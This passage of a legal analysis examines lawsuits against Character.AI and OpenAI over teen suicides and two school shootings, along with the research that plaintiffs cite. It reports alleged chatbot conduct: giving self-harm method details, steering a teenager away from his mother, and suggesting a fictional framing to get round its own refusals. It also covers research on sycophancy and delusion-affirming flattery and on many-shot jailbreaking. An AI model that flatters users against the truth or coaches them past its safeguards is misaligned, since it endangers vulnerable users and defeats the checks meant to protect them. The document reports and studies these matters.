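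The closest rulings come from other kinds of cases. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about scam advertisements, a court found it plausible that text and images chosen entirely by Meta's AI tool were Meta's own creation. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, call that conclusion unprecedented. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the court only assumed the allegations were true and that its ruling does not bind other courts.

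Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at the dismissal stage when claimants allege that an AI tool materially contributed to unlawful content. Quinn Emanuel observes that judges in early generative AI cases have applied ordinary legal principles without discussing Section 230, and expects claims about design and duty of care to pose the greater danger to developers. Both firms represented defendants in *Garcia*, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

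Neither defence is settled. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI, but left the novel questions open (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The same year, a federal judge let a ChatGPT murder-suicide case continue, but his ruling was about its overlap with a state court case (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The National Law Review expects the consolidated California suits against OpenAI to have to address both free speech and Section 230. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow has argued in federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

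### The settlement and what it left undecided

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court, in a filing quoted by Dawn, that they had reached "a mediated settlement in principle". It covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google. CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

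Some news reports went further than the record supports. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* states that the licensing deal "made Google liable", but no court found Google liable. Conway had held only that Google could be liable if Garcia's allegations were true.

Because the case settled, no court decided what a careful chatbot company would have done for a teenager in Sewell's position. Other developers cannot learn from *Garcia* whether reasonable care required age checks, a crisis message or an alert to a parent. The courts also did not rule on whether research like the *Stochastic Parrots* paper is enough to prove knowledge once the defence has presented its own evidence.

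Much of the evidence may never become public. Garcia's lawyers had questioned both founders under oath and obtained the licence agreement with Google, but parts of the brief that cites this material are blacked out. Garcia told the Senate subcommittee that she had not been allowed to see some of her son's last messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets. A trial might have made such records public. They would have interested researchers, because months of real conversations with a vulnerable user are hard to obtain.

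The settlement helped later claimants in one respect, by leaving Conway's ruling in place. Goldman had expected an appeal, and a higher court might have reversed Conway on free speech or on what counts as a product. Lawyers can now cite the ruling as a published decision, though only on what a claimant must allege.

Character Technologies still has to defend its design choices in another case. On 8 January, the day after the settlement filing, Kentucky sued the company and its founders. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* alleges unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices. If the case reaches judgment, it could produce some of the findings that *Garcia* did not.

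Before it settled, the company had also barred users under eighteen from open-ended chats, according to eWEEK. Garcia's suit may have contributed to that change, but other families were suing as well, and the Senate had held a hearing on chatbots and children. The app's twelve-and-over rating ended about two months before Garcia filed, so her suit cannot have caused that.

A claimant suing a different chatbot company could cite the ban much as the barge owners cited the one towing line that supplied radios.

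## The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. By 1 December 2026 theirs was one of 33 cases that one judge was handling together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No jury has heard any of them, and the reported rulings in the group deal with procedure, so the families' claims about OpenAI's conduct are still allegations. But their lawyers have had to set out what OpenAI knew, when it knew it and what it should have done, and for much of this they rely on published research and the company's own documents.

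### Raine v. OpenAI

Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* says that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Within a few months he was telling it about his anxiety and then about suicide. The complaint alleges that the chatbot gave him information about methods, advised him against confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. It sometimes suggested crisis resources but continued the conversation. Once, it resisted a question, then answered after Adam said he was writing about a character. The complaint alleges that the chatbot had suggested this kind of explanation.

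The Raines are suing several OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. They bring strict liability and negligence claims, each covering defective design and failure to warn, as well as claims for wrongful death and unfair business practices. They want damages and a court order requiring changes to the product, including mandatory age checks, parental controls, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

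### How one case became thirty-three

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had also brought *Garcia*, filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025. Four were over deaths. In the other three, users who survived said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. All eight cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, and harm in or after April 2025.

The lawyers asked for one judge to handle the cases, and OpenAI supported the request. The Raines objected, as did First County Bank, the executor for Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. His order, published with the petition as San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), grouped twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 and paused them until a coordination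 judge took over. Coordination lets the parties share documents and witnesses, but each claimant must still prove what caused their own injury.

Judge Ethan Schulman is now overseeing the cases. In July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court there could soon be 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. In August Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The February order set no trial date, and none had been reported by early December.

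In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits, which it expects will join the group. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list a fourth from the same day and note that nine states are also suing OpenAI. One of the new cases, the group's first from the Middle East, concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, steered him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

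Mathias died a year after Adam. By then OpenAI had said much more in public about the dangers, so it will be harder for the company to argue that it could not have known about them. But OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so Mathias's last conversations were probably with a newer model. Studies of GPT-4o may not explain much about the newer model's behavior.

Other suits go beyond the original pattern. Tech Observer (2026) reports that Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, filed a related suit in May 2026 alleging that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025. In another suit, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive.

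Two judges outside the coordinated group have made more substantive rulings. In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a hearing in May, after his former girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The emergency order was not a finding of fault. The same day, in the murder-suicide ruling mentioned earlier, a federal judge let Soelberg's estate proceed with its own suit, citing "substantial doubt" that the San Francisco case would settle everything in it (Daily Journal, 2026).

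### The rules on self-harm

The Raines' most concrete design allegation involves the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. According to the complaint, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI instead instructed the model to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

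These documents help the plaintiffs argue breach and show that a safer design was feasible. If OpenAI once ran the stricter rule, it can hardly claim the rule was impossible or too expensive. The jury would still have to decide whether the stricter rule was safer. The 2024 document also instructed the model not to encourage self-harm, to urge users to seek support and to offer crisis resources. Suicide-prevention advice generally favours listening to people in distress, and OpenAI could argue that a flat refusal leaves them more alone.

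According to the complaint, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April. The timing is consistent with both the family's account of the February change and a worsening illness.

### Shortened testing

The complaint alleges that Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". The Adams estate makes a similar claim and, according to Fortune (2025), accuses Microsoft of approving the release while knowing that testing had been cut short.

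Some public support for the plaintiffs' claims comes from people who worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned the week GPT-4o came out and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to finish GPT-4o's safety tests in about a week. OpenAI told the paper that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

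This evidence helps the families prove breach, and it could support punitive damages if a jury believed that executives had knowingly overridden objections. It is weaker on causation. The hurried tests that the Post reported were part of OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Another month of those tests would probably not have shown what happens when a distressed teenager talks to the model every night. The families need to show that a careful company would have tested the model in long emotional conversations and changed the product because of the results.

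### Long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post conceding that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For a claimant, this is close to an admission that the danger exists. But the post appeared four months after Adam's death, and OpenAI wrote only that it had learned this "over time". Internal test results would show when the company learned this, and the families can demand those results before trial.

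Published research gave some earlier warning. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024), a paper from Anthropic, showed that very long prompts could override the safety training of several companies' models, including OpenAI's, and that the effect grew with length. It came out a month before GPT-4o. OpenAI could dispute that the paper put it on notice, because the paper studied deliberate attacks rather than a teenager's ordinary conversation. A claimant could answer that evidence from a related setting should have led OpenAI to test its own product, as the court held for the insulation makers in *Borel*.

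### Messages that OpenAI's systems flagged

The allegation about flagged messages concerns what OpenAI knew about Adam. According to the complaint, the company's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The weekly number rose from two or three in December to more than twenty in April. The complaint also cites OpenAI's documentation for the claim that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 per cent accuracy.

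That accuracy figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people in crisis are a small share of users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 700 million users that is about a million people. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about seven million people who were not at risk, so only about one flag in eight would be right. Having staff review every flag would be a heavy burden under the Hand formula.

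Adam's record is much stronger evidence than a single flag. A system that reacted only to repeated, high-confidence flags on the same account would raise far fewer false alarms. An automatic response, such as refusing to discuss methods further, also costs much less than a human reviewer. Researchers could help courts by publishing how many users in crisis such a system would identify and how many others it would interrupt.

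OpenAI may argue that it had no duty to step in. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to professional help. The families answer that ChatGPT's replies made things worse, which goes beyond failing to help. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, which offers another route to liability. Under that doctrine, someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, for instance if people relied on the protection. The doctrine might cover a company that monitors for self-harm, but it could then discourage companies from monitoring at all.

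### Sycophancy and what OpenAI knew

All the early complaints allege sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering its users. It is also the allegation with the most alignment research behind it. The petition for coordination describes "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" as a design feature.

Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, measured the habit in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They gave models a short biography of a user, then asked a question on which the user probably had a view. On philosophy and AI research questions, the largest models tested chose the user's likely answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

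Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found the same tendency in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One of them wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when a user challenged its answer. Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements of which reply is better. In the study, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, so this training could teach a model to flatter.

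OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the numerical tests and user trials looked good, and none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that the behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

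The link between the paper and the failure is very strong for a claimant, because the paper had identified the mechanism eighteen months earlier and OpenAI had no release test for it. But Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the withdrawn version can't have contributed to his death, and the withdrawal can't show what OpenAI knew while he was alive. The withdrawal will be much more useful to families whose relatives died later in 2025.

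The earlier documents matter more for Adam's case. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o discussed the risk that users would become emotionally reliant on the model, mainly in its voice mode. In March 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial with 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not randomly assign how much each person used ChatGPT, so lonely people may have used it more.

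By early 2025 the field had clearly accepted that models were sycophantic. It is less clear whether it had accepted that sycophancy could endanger a suicidal user, since the early studies measured opinions and factual errors. California's test for failure to warn requires general acceptance of the risk itself. The petition tries to fill the gap with psychological research, including *Chatbots and Mental Health* by De Freitas and colleagues. That paper found that companion apps often failed to recognise signs of distress, but the petition cites it for a claim about ChatGPT, which was not the kind of app it studied.

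### Whether a less sycophantic ChatGPT was feasible

The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that claimants may struggle to show that a safer design was feasible, because nobody programs a language model's individual replies. Sycophancy research offers a partial answer, since a developer can change how often a model flatters people without knowing why it wrote any particular sentence.

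Wei and colleagues at Google found in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) that models repeated users' views less often after a little extra training on examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion. Their tests used short questions, so a court could doubt that the method would have worked on a commercial chatbot over months of intimate conversation.

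OpenAI's later models are better evidence. GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic replies to under 6 per cent of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Soon after the Raines sued, Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's public statement that it had made significant progress on sycophancy and emotional reliance. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test closer to the facts of these cases. Clinicians reviewed replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

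These results show what OpenAI could do in the second half of 2025, but the families of people who died earlier must prove that it could have done the same before those deaths. The families may also have trouble getting the evidence before a jury. California's Evidence Code bars claimants from using a later repair to prove negligence, so that companies are not punished for fixing things. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the California Supreme Court held that the bar does not apply to strict liability. The jury might therefore be allowed to consider GPT-5's improvement on a strict liability claim but not on a negligence claim.

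A less sycophantic model also has a drawback, because users like being agreed with. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI could present the complaints as proof that GPT-4o had real benefits, while the families would say that users' attachment to the model was the defect.

### Whether sycophancy caused a death

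Cheng and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring how sycophancy affects people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 people, some discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet trusted the chatbot more.

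Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so they could show that sycophancy caused the change in attitudes. But those were attitudes to a quarrel after a short exchange, and nobody could ethically run such an experiment on suicidal teenagers.

Two studies from 2026 examine more serious harm with other methods. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and judged that fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The patterns they found included flattering confirmation of users' delusions. The study helps estimate how common the danger is, but the researchers did not track which users came to harm.

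Chandra and colleagues, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The simulated user could still become confident of something false, even if the chatbot never made up facts and even if the user knew it might be sycophantic. If real people respond the same way, a warning label would not have been enough. That would help the families' design claims but could hurt their failure-to-warn claims, which require showing that a warning would have made a difference.

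This research can show at most that sycophantic chatbots are capable of causing the kind of harm Adam Raine suffered. Proof that sycophancy caused his death must come from his own history. The families have better records than Clarence Borel had, because ChatGPT's logs contain every message, whereas nobody recorded how much asbestos dust Borel breathed on each job. An expert could even give Adam's messages to a less sycophantic model and show the jury its replies. The comparison would be imperfect, because different replies would have led Adam to write different messages, and it could not show whether he would have lived.

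### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but led with the defense that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

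Earlier illness does not by itself defeat the claim. In California a defendant's conduct need only be a substantial factor in the harm, even if there were other causes. Suicide raises a further difficulty because a California appeal court held in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) that a merely negligent defendant is not liable if the person understood the act and could control the impulse. The families will probably need psychiatric evidence on this point, which studies of chatbots cannot provide.

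The hundred referrals could help either side. They show that a safeguard existed and worked many times, but also that the system repeatedly detected signs of a crisis, and a jury may ask why it kept answering.

OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT by breaking the terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using the chatbot for self-harm or getting round its safeguards. The terms also told users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. But under California's model jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, because it had written rules about self-harm and built software to detect it. A jury could still reduce the damages if it thought Adam partly at fault.

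The terms are unlikely to protect OpenAI as a contract either. California courts do not let makers disclaim strict liability for physical injury, and minors can usually cancel their agreements. The terms may offer more protection against the adult claimants' negligence claims.

Finally, OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service" and not a product. The judge in *Garcia* rejected a similar argument under Florida law, but a California trial judge accepted one from Facebook in 2023. If Schulman agrees with OpenAI, the families will lose their strict liability claims, which give them their clearest way to show a jury how much safer the next model was.

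## The Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge shootings

Victims of two school shootings are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the shooters. One attack was at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025 and the other in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Judges will have to decide whether a developer owes a duty of care to people whom its users attack. Many claims over catastrophic misuse would depend on the same question, because victims of a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen will seldom be customers of the company whose model the attacker used. As of 8 December 2026, no reported ruling had answered it for either shooting.

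### Florida State University

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at the Florida State University student union and wounded several other people. Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court in May 2026. Elizabeth Mall filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) against the company in July, and at least two other people have sued.

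Joshi's complaint draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained. It alleges that in hundreds of chats over several months, Ikner told ChatGPT that he was lonely and depressed, and asked about suicide, Nazism and earlier school shootings. The chatbot allegedly identified guns in his photographs, explained how to use them, and told him roughly how many deaths would attract national news coverage and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, the complaint says, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU, and then what would happen to the shooter. ChatGPT allegedly answered both questions and did not pass the conversation to a human reviewer.

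OpenAI denied any wrongdoing when Joshi sued, PBS reported. In September 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it had no way of knowing Ikner's plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Joshi says the conversations, taken together, would have alerted "any thinking human" to an imminent plan. But many of the questions look harmless on their own, since students have ordinary reasons to ask when the union is busy, and hunters to ask about shotguns. To recognise the danger, OpenAI would have needed a system that connected remarks made weeks apart. Joshi points out that ChatGPT recalled that Ikner had recently become a Christian, so it had some memory of earlier chats. That does not show that OpenAI could have used this memory to detect threats in April 2025.

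There was also little time to intervene. The complaint alleges that Ikner reached a campus car park at about eleven and attacked an hour later. An automatic refusal could have taken effect at once, but a human reviewer might not have read the last messages and reached the police in time.

The complaint lists fourteen safeguards that OpenAI allegedly knew about. They include classifiers that infer a user's intent, a memory that tracks signs of risk across chats, and reviewers who can call the police. The complaint offers no evidence of how well any of them works, and the links attached to most of them lead to Google searches. The complaint does cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which reported that it had too little time and access to assess OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models robustly. But OpenAI released those models only the day before the shooting, and by then Ikner had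 already been using ChatGPT for months.

Mall's complaint makes better use of research. It argues that developers can adjust a chatbot's personality, citing Anthropic's work on "persona vectors", which are patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. The work would help show that a different design was feasible, but Anthropic published it after the shooting, so Mall would still need evidence of what OpenAI could have done by April 2025.

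### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. In March, the family of Maya Gebala, a girl who was badly wounded, sued OpenAI in the British Columbia Supreme Court, alleging that it had "specific knowledge" of the planning (Fortune, 2026). Seven suits followed in a San Francisco federal court in April. Thirty more in September brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

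The plaintiffs' main allegation is that OpenAI decided, eight months before the attack, not to alert police to Van Rootselaar. They say the company's monitoring system flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". Edelson PC (2026), the firm that filed the April suits, says that a safety team judged her a credible and specific threat to real people and urged the company's leaders to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The leaders allegedly overruled the team and only closed the account. The September complaints add that officials responsible for public relations overrode the safety team, according to MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026).

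OpenAI has acknowledged part of this, saying that it banned the account in June 2025 and did not alert the police. It says Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which it learned of only after the shooting (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Sam Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). His apology does not settle whether the company had a legal duty to alert them.

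The claim that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team remains an allegation. The British Columbia government also makes it in a suit filed on 21 September, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

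A fuller version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss became public on 7 December, weeks after filing, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). In the motion, OpenAI denies having the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI adds that after a run of safer replies, she complained about the new version and said she would use another company's model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by over 90 per cent.

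These figures support an argument that the safeguards often worked and that stricter ones would have sent her to a competitor. They may also help the plaintiffs, because few users can have triggered 1,800 refusals, and if many of those refusals came from the second account, a jury could ask why OpenAI did not notice that account. The Canadian Press also cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional.

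OpenAI has separately argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed in their entirety, but her order addressed public access, not duty.

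### When a company must protect strangers

American law does not generally require people to control others or to warn of dangers they did not create. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her.

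The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. It based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Depending on the facts, the therapist might have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps.

California has since limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a youth in custody had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a child within a day. The court found no duty to warn, partly because he had not threatened a specific child. Under a 1985 statute, therapists are liable only if a patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

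OpenAI can therefore argue that it is not a therapist and that Van Rootselaar's victims were not identifiable. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI should have called the police, who could have investigated a known user without a list of victims. A court would still have to extend *Tarasoff* to a company that does not treat its hundreds of millions of users as patients. Joshi may find it even harder to win this argument, because a Florida appeals court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991).

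Claims about what ChatGPT wrote do not face the same obstacle, because the accusation is that OpenAI added to the danger, not just that it failed to stop it. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held that the station owed the driver a duty of care because its broadcasts had created the risk.

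In *Garcia*, Judge Conway held that releasing Character.AI created a foreseeable risk and therefore a duty under Florida law. Her ruling does not bind the judges hearing the FSU cases, and it concerned harm to a user of the app, Sewell Setzer, rather than to a third party. But the Florida Supreme Court has allowed liability to people who had no dealings with the defendant. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), it held that a shop that sells a gun to someone it knows to be drunk can be liable to the person the buyer shoots.

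The K-Mart clerk dealt with the buyer in person, but the FSU complaint does not say that any OpenAI employee saw Ikner's messages before the attack. In Tumbler Ridge, employees allegedly read the shooter's messages and debated what to do. On the allegations so far, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have the better case on what the company knew, while the chatbot's answers match the attack more closely in the FSU case.

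### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

Even if a court finds a duty, OpenAI can argue that the shooter's decision to kill was a superseding cause of the deaths, meaning a later event that relieves a careless defendant of liability. A deliberate crime often counts as one, but not if the defendant's conduct was careless because that kind of crime was likely. For example, a jury would be unlikely to excuse a bodyguard who left his post just because the attacker acted deliberately.

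California's model jury instruction requires the defendant to prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit this type of act. OpenAI will struggle to prove this if a jury accepts that its system had labelled Van Rootselaar's account as showing planning for gun violence.

The plaintiffs would still have to show that the missing precaution would have made a difference. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports British Columbia's assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The police would have had eight months to act, but it is uncertain what they would have found or been allowed to do. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist did call the police, but this did not prevent the killing.

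In the FSU case, OpenAI could say that much of what ChatGPT told Ikner was easy to find elsewhere. Safety researchers study a similar question when they measure "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with other sources such as a search engine. Most of this work concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks. If victims of such an attack sued, a study that found large uplift could help them prove causation, and one that found little could defeat their claim. Uplift studies are less informative about the other half of Joshi's theory, that months of friendly conversation emboldened Ikner to act.

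### How better detection can enlarge the duty

OpenAI's defence in Florida depends on its not having known about the plan. Research on detecting misuse could make that defence much harder for the next developer. If a published method reliably identifies users planning violence, it shows that the danger can be discovered and that a precaution against it exists. A company that runs the method may also learn of particular threats, and a court is more likely to expect it to act on them.

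Mall's complaint already uses OpenAI's safeguards in this way. It quotes the company's August 2025 statement that it sends the conversations of users who plan to harm others to a small team of reviewers, and may refer imminent threats to the police. The complaint calls this a design feature that OpenAI controlled and so could have designed better. Joshi goes further and argues that OpenAI's founding mission to benefit "all of humanity" was a voluntary promise to protect the public. A court is more likely to find an undertaking in the specific reporting policy than in a mission statement. But OpenAI published the policy after the FSU shooting and after banning Van Rootselaar's first account, and under the policy OpenAI only "may" call the police.

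Companies could respond by monitoring chats less, much as Ramakrishnan fears that liability discourages testing. A rule modelled on California's therapist statute might encourage this, because the statute depends on what the patient told the therapist, and a company whose staff never read chats could say that nobody received the threat. Ordinary negligence gives less protection to a company that avoids looking, since a jury can ask what a careful developer would have discovered. If one competitor runs an effective detector, companies without one are in much the same position as the tug owners without working radios.

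Legislators could reduce AI companies' incentive to avoid monitoring for threats. California law protects therapists from liability if they make reasonable efforts to inform both the victim and the police. A similar rule could protect AI companies that monitor for serious threats and follow a set reporting procedure, even if the police do not prevent the attack.

### False alarms and privacy

Psychiatrists objected in *Tarasoff* that predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority answered that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". Under the same duty, a chatbot company could give far more unnecessary warnings than a therapist, because a therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients and ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in 2025.

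Suppose 70 of those users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 63 real attackers and about 70,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in 1,100 would be right. If human reviewers then cleared 99 per cent of the innocent users and none of the attackers, OpenAI would report about 760 people to the police, and about one in twelve of them would be planning an attack.

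At fifteen minutes a flag, the review would take about 440 people one working week. A company of OpenAI's size could afford that. The larger burden under the Hand formula would fall on the 700 innocent people whom the police would investigate, some of whom might be novelists or frightened teenagers. These figures are invented, and researchers could help courts a great deal by publishing real ones. The objection is also weaker when reviewers have already examined an account and judged the threat credible, as the safety team allegedly did in Tumbler Ridge.

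Reviewers can also wrongly overrule a flag. According to Edelson PC, the plaintiff in the stalking case over a suspended ChatGPT account alleges that OpenAI's system had flagged the man for "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer restored his access.

A duty to report could also make people less willing to confide. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states' rules for therapists and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. Dangerous patients may have stopped talking about their plans, or therapists may have stopped treating them. The estimate may reflect other differences between states, and chatbot users may behave differently from patients. But a chatbot user who fears a report can switch to a downloadable model that no company monitors.

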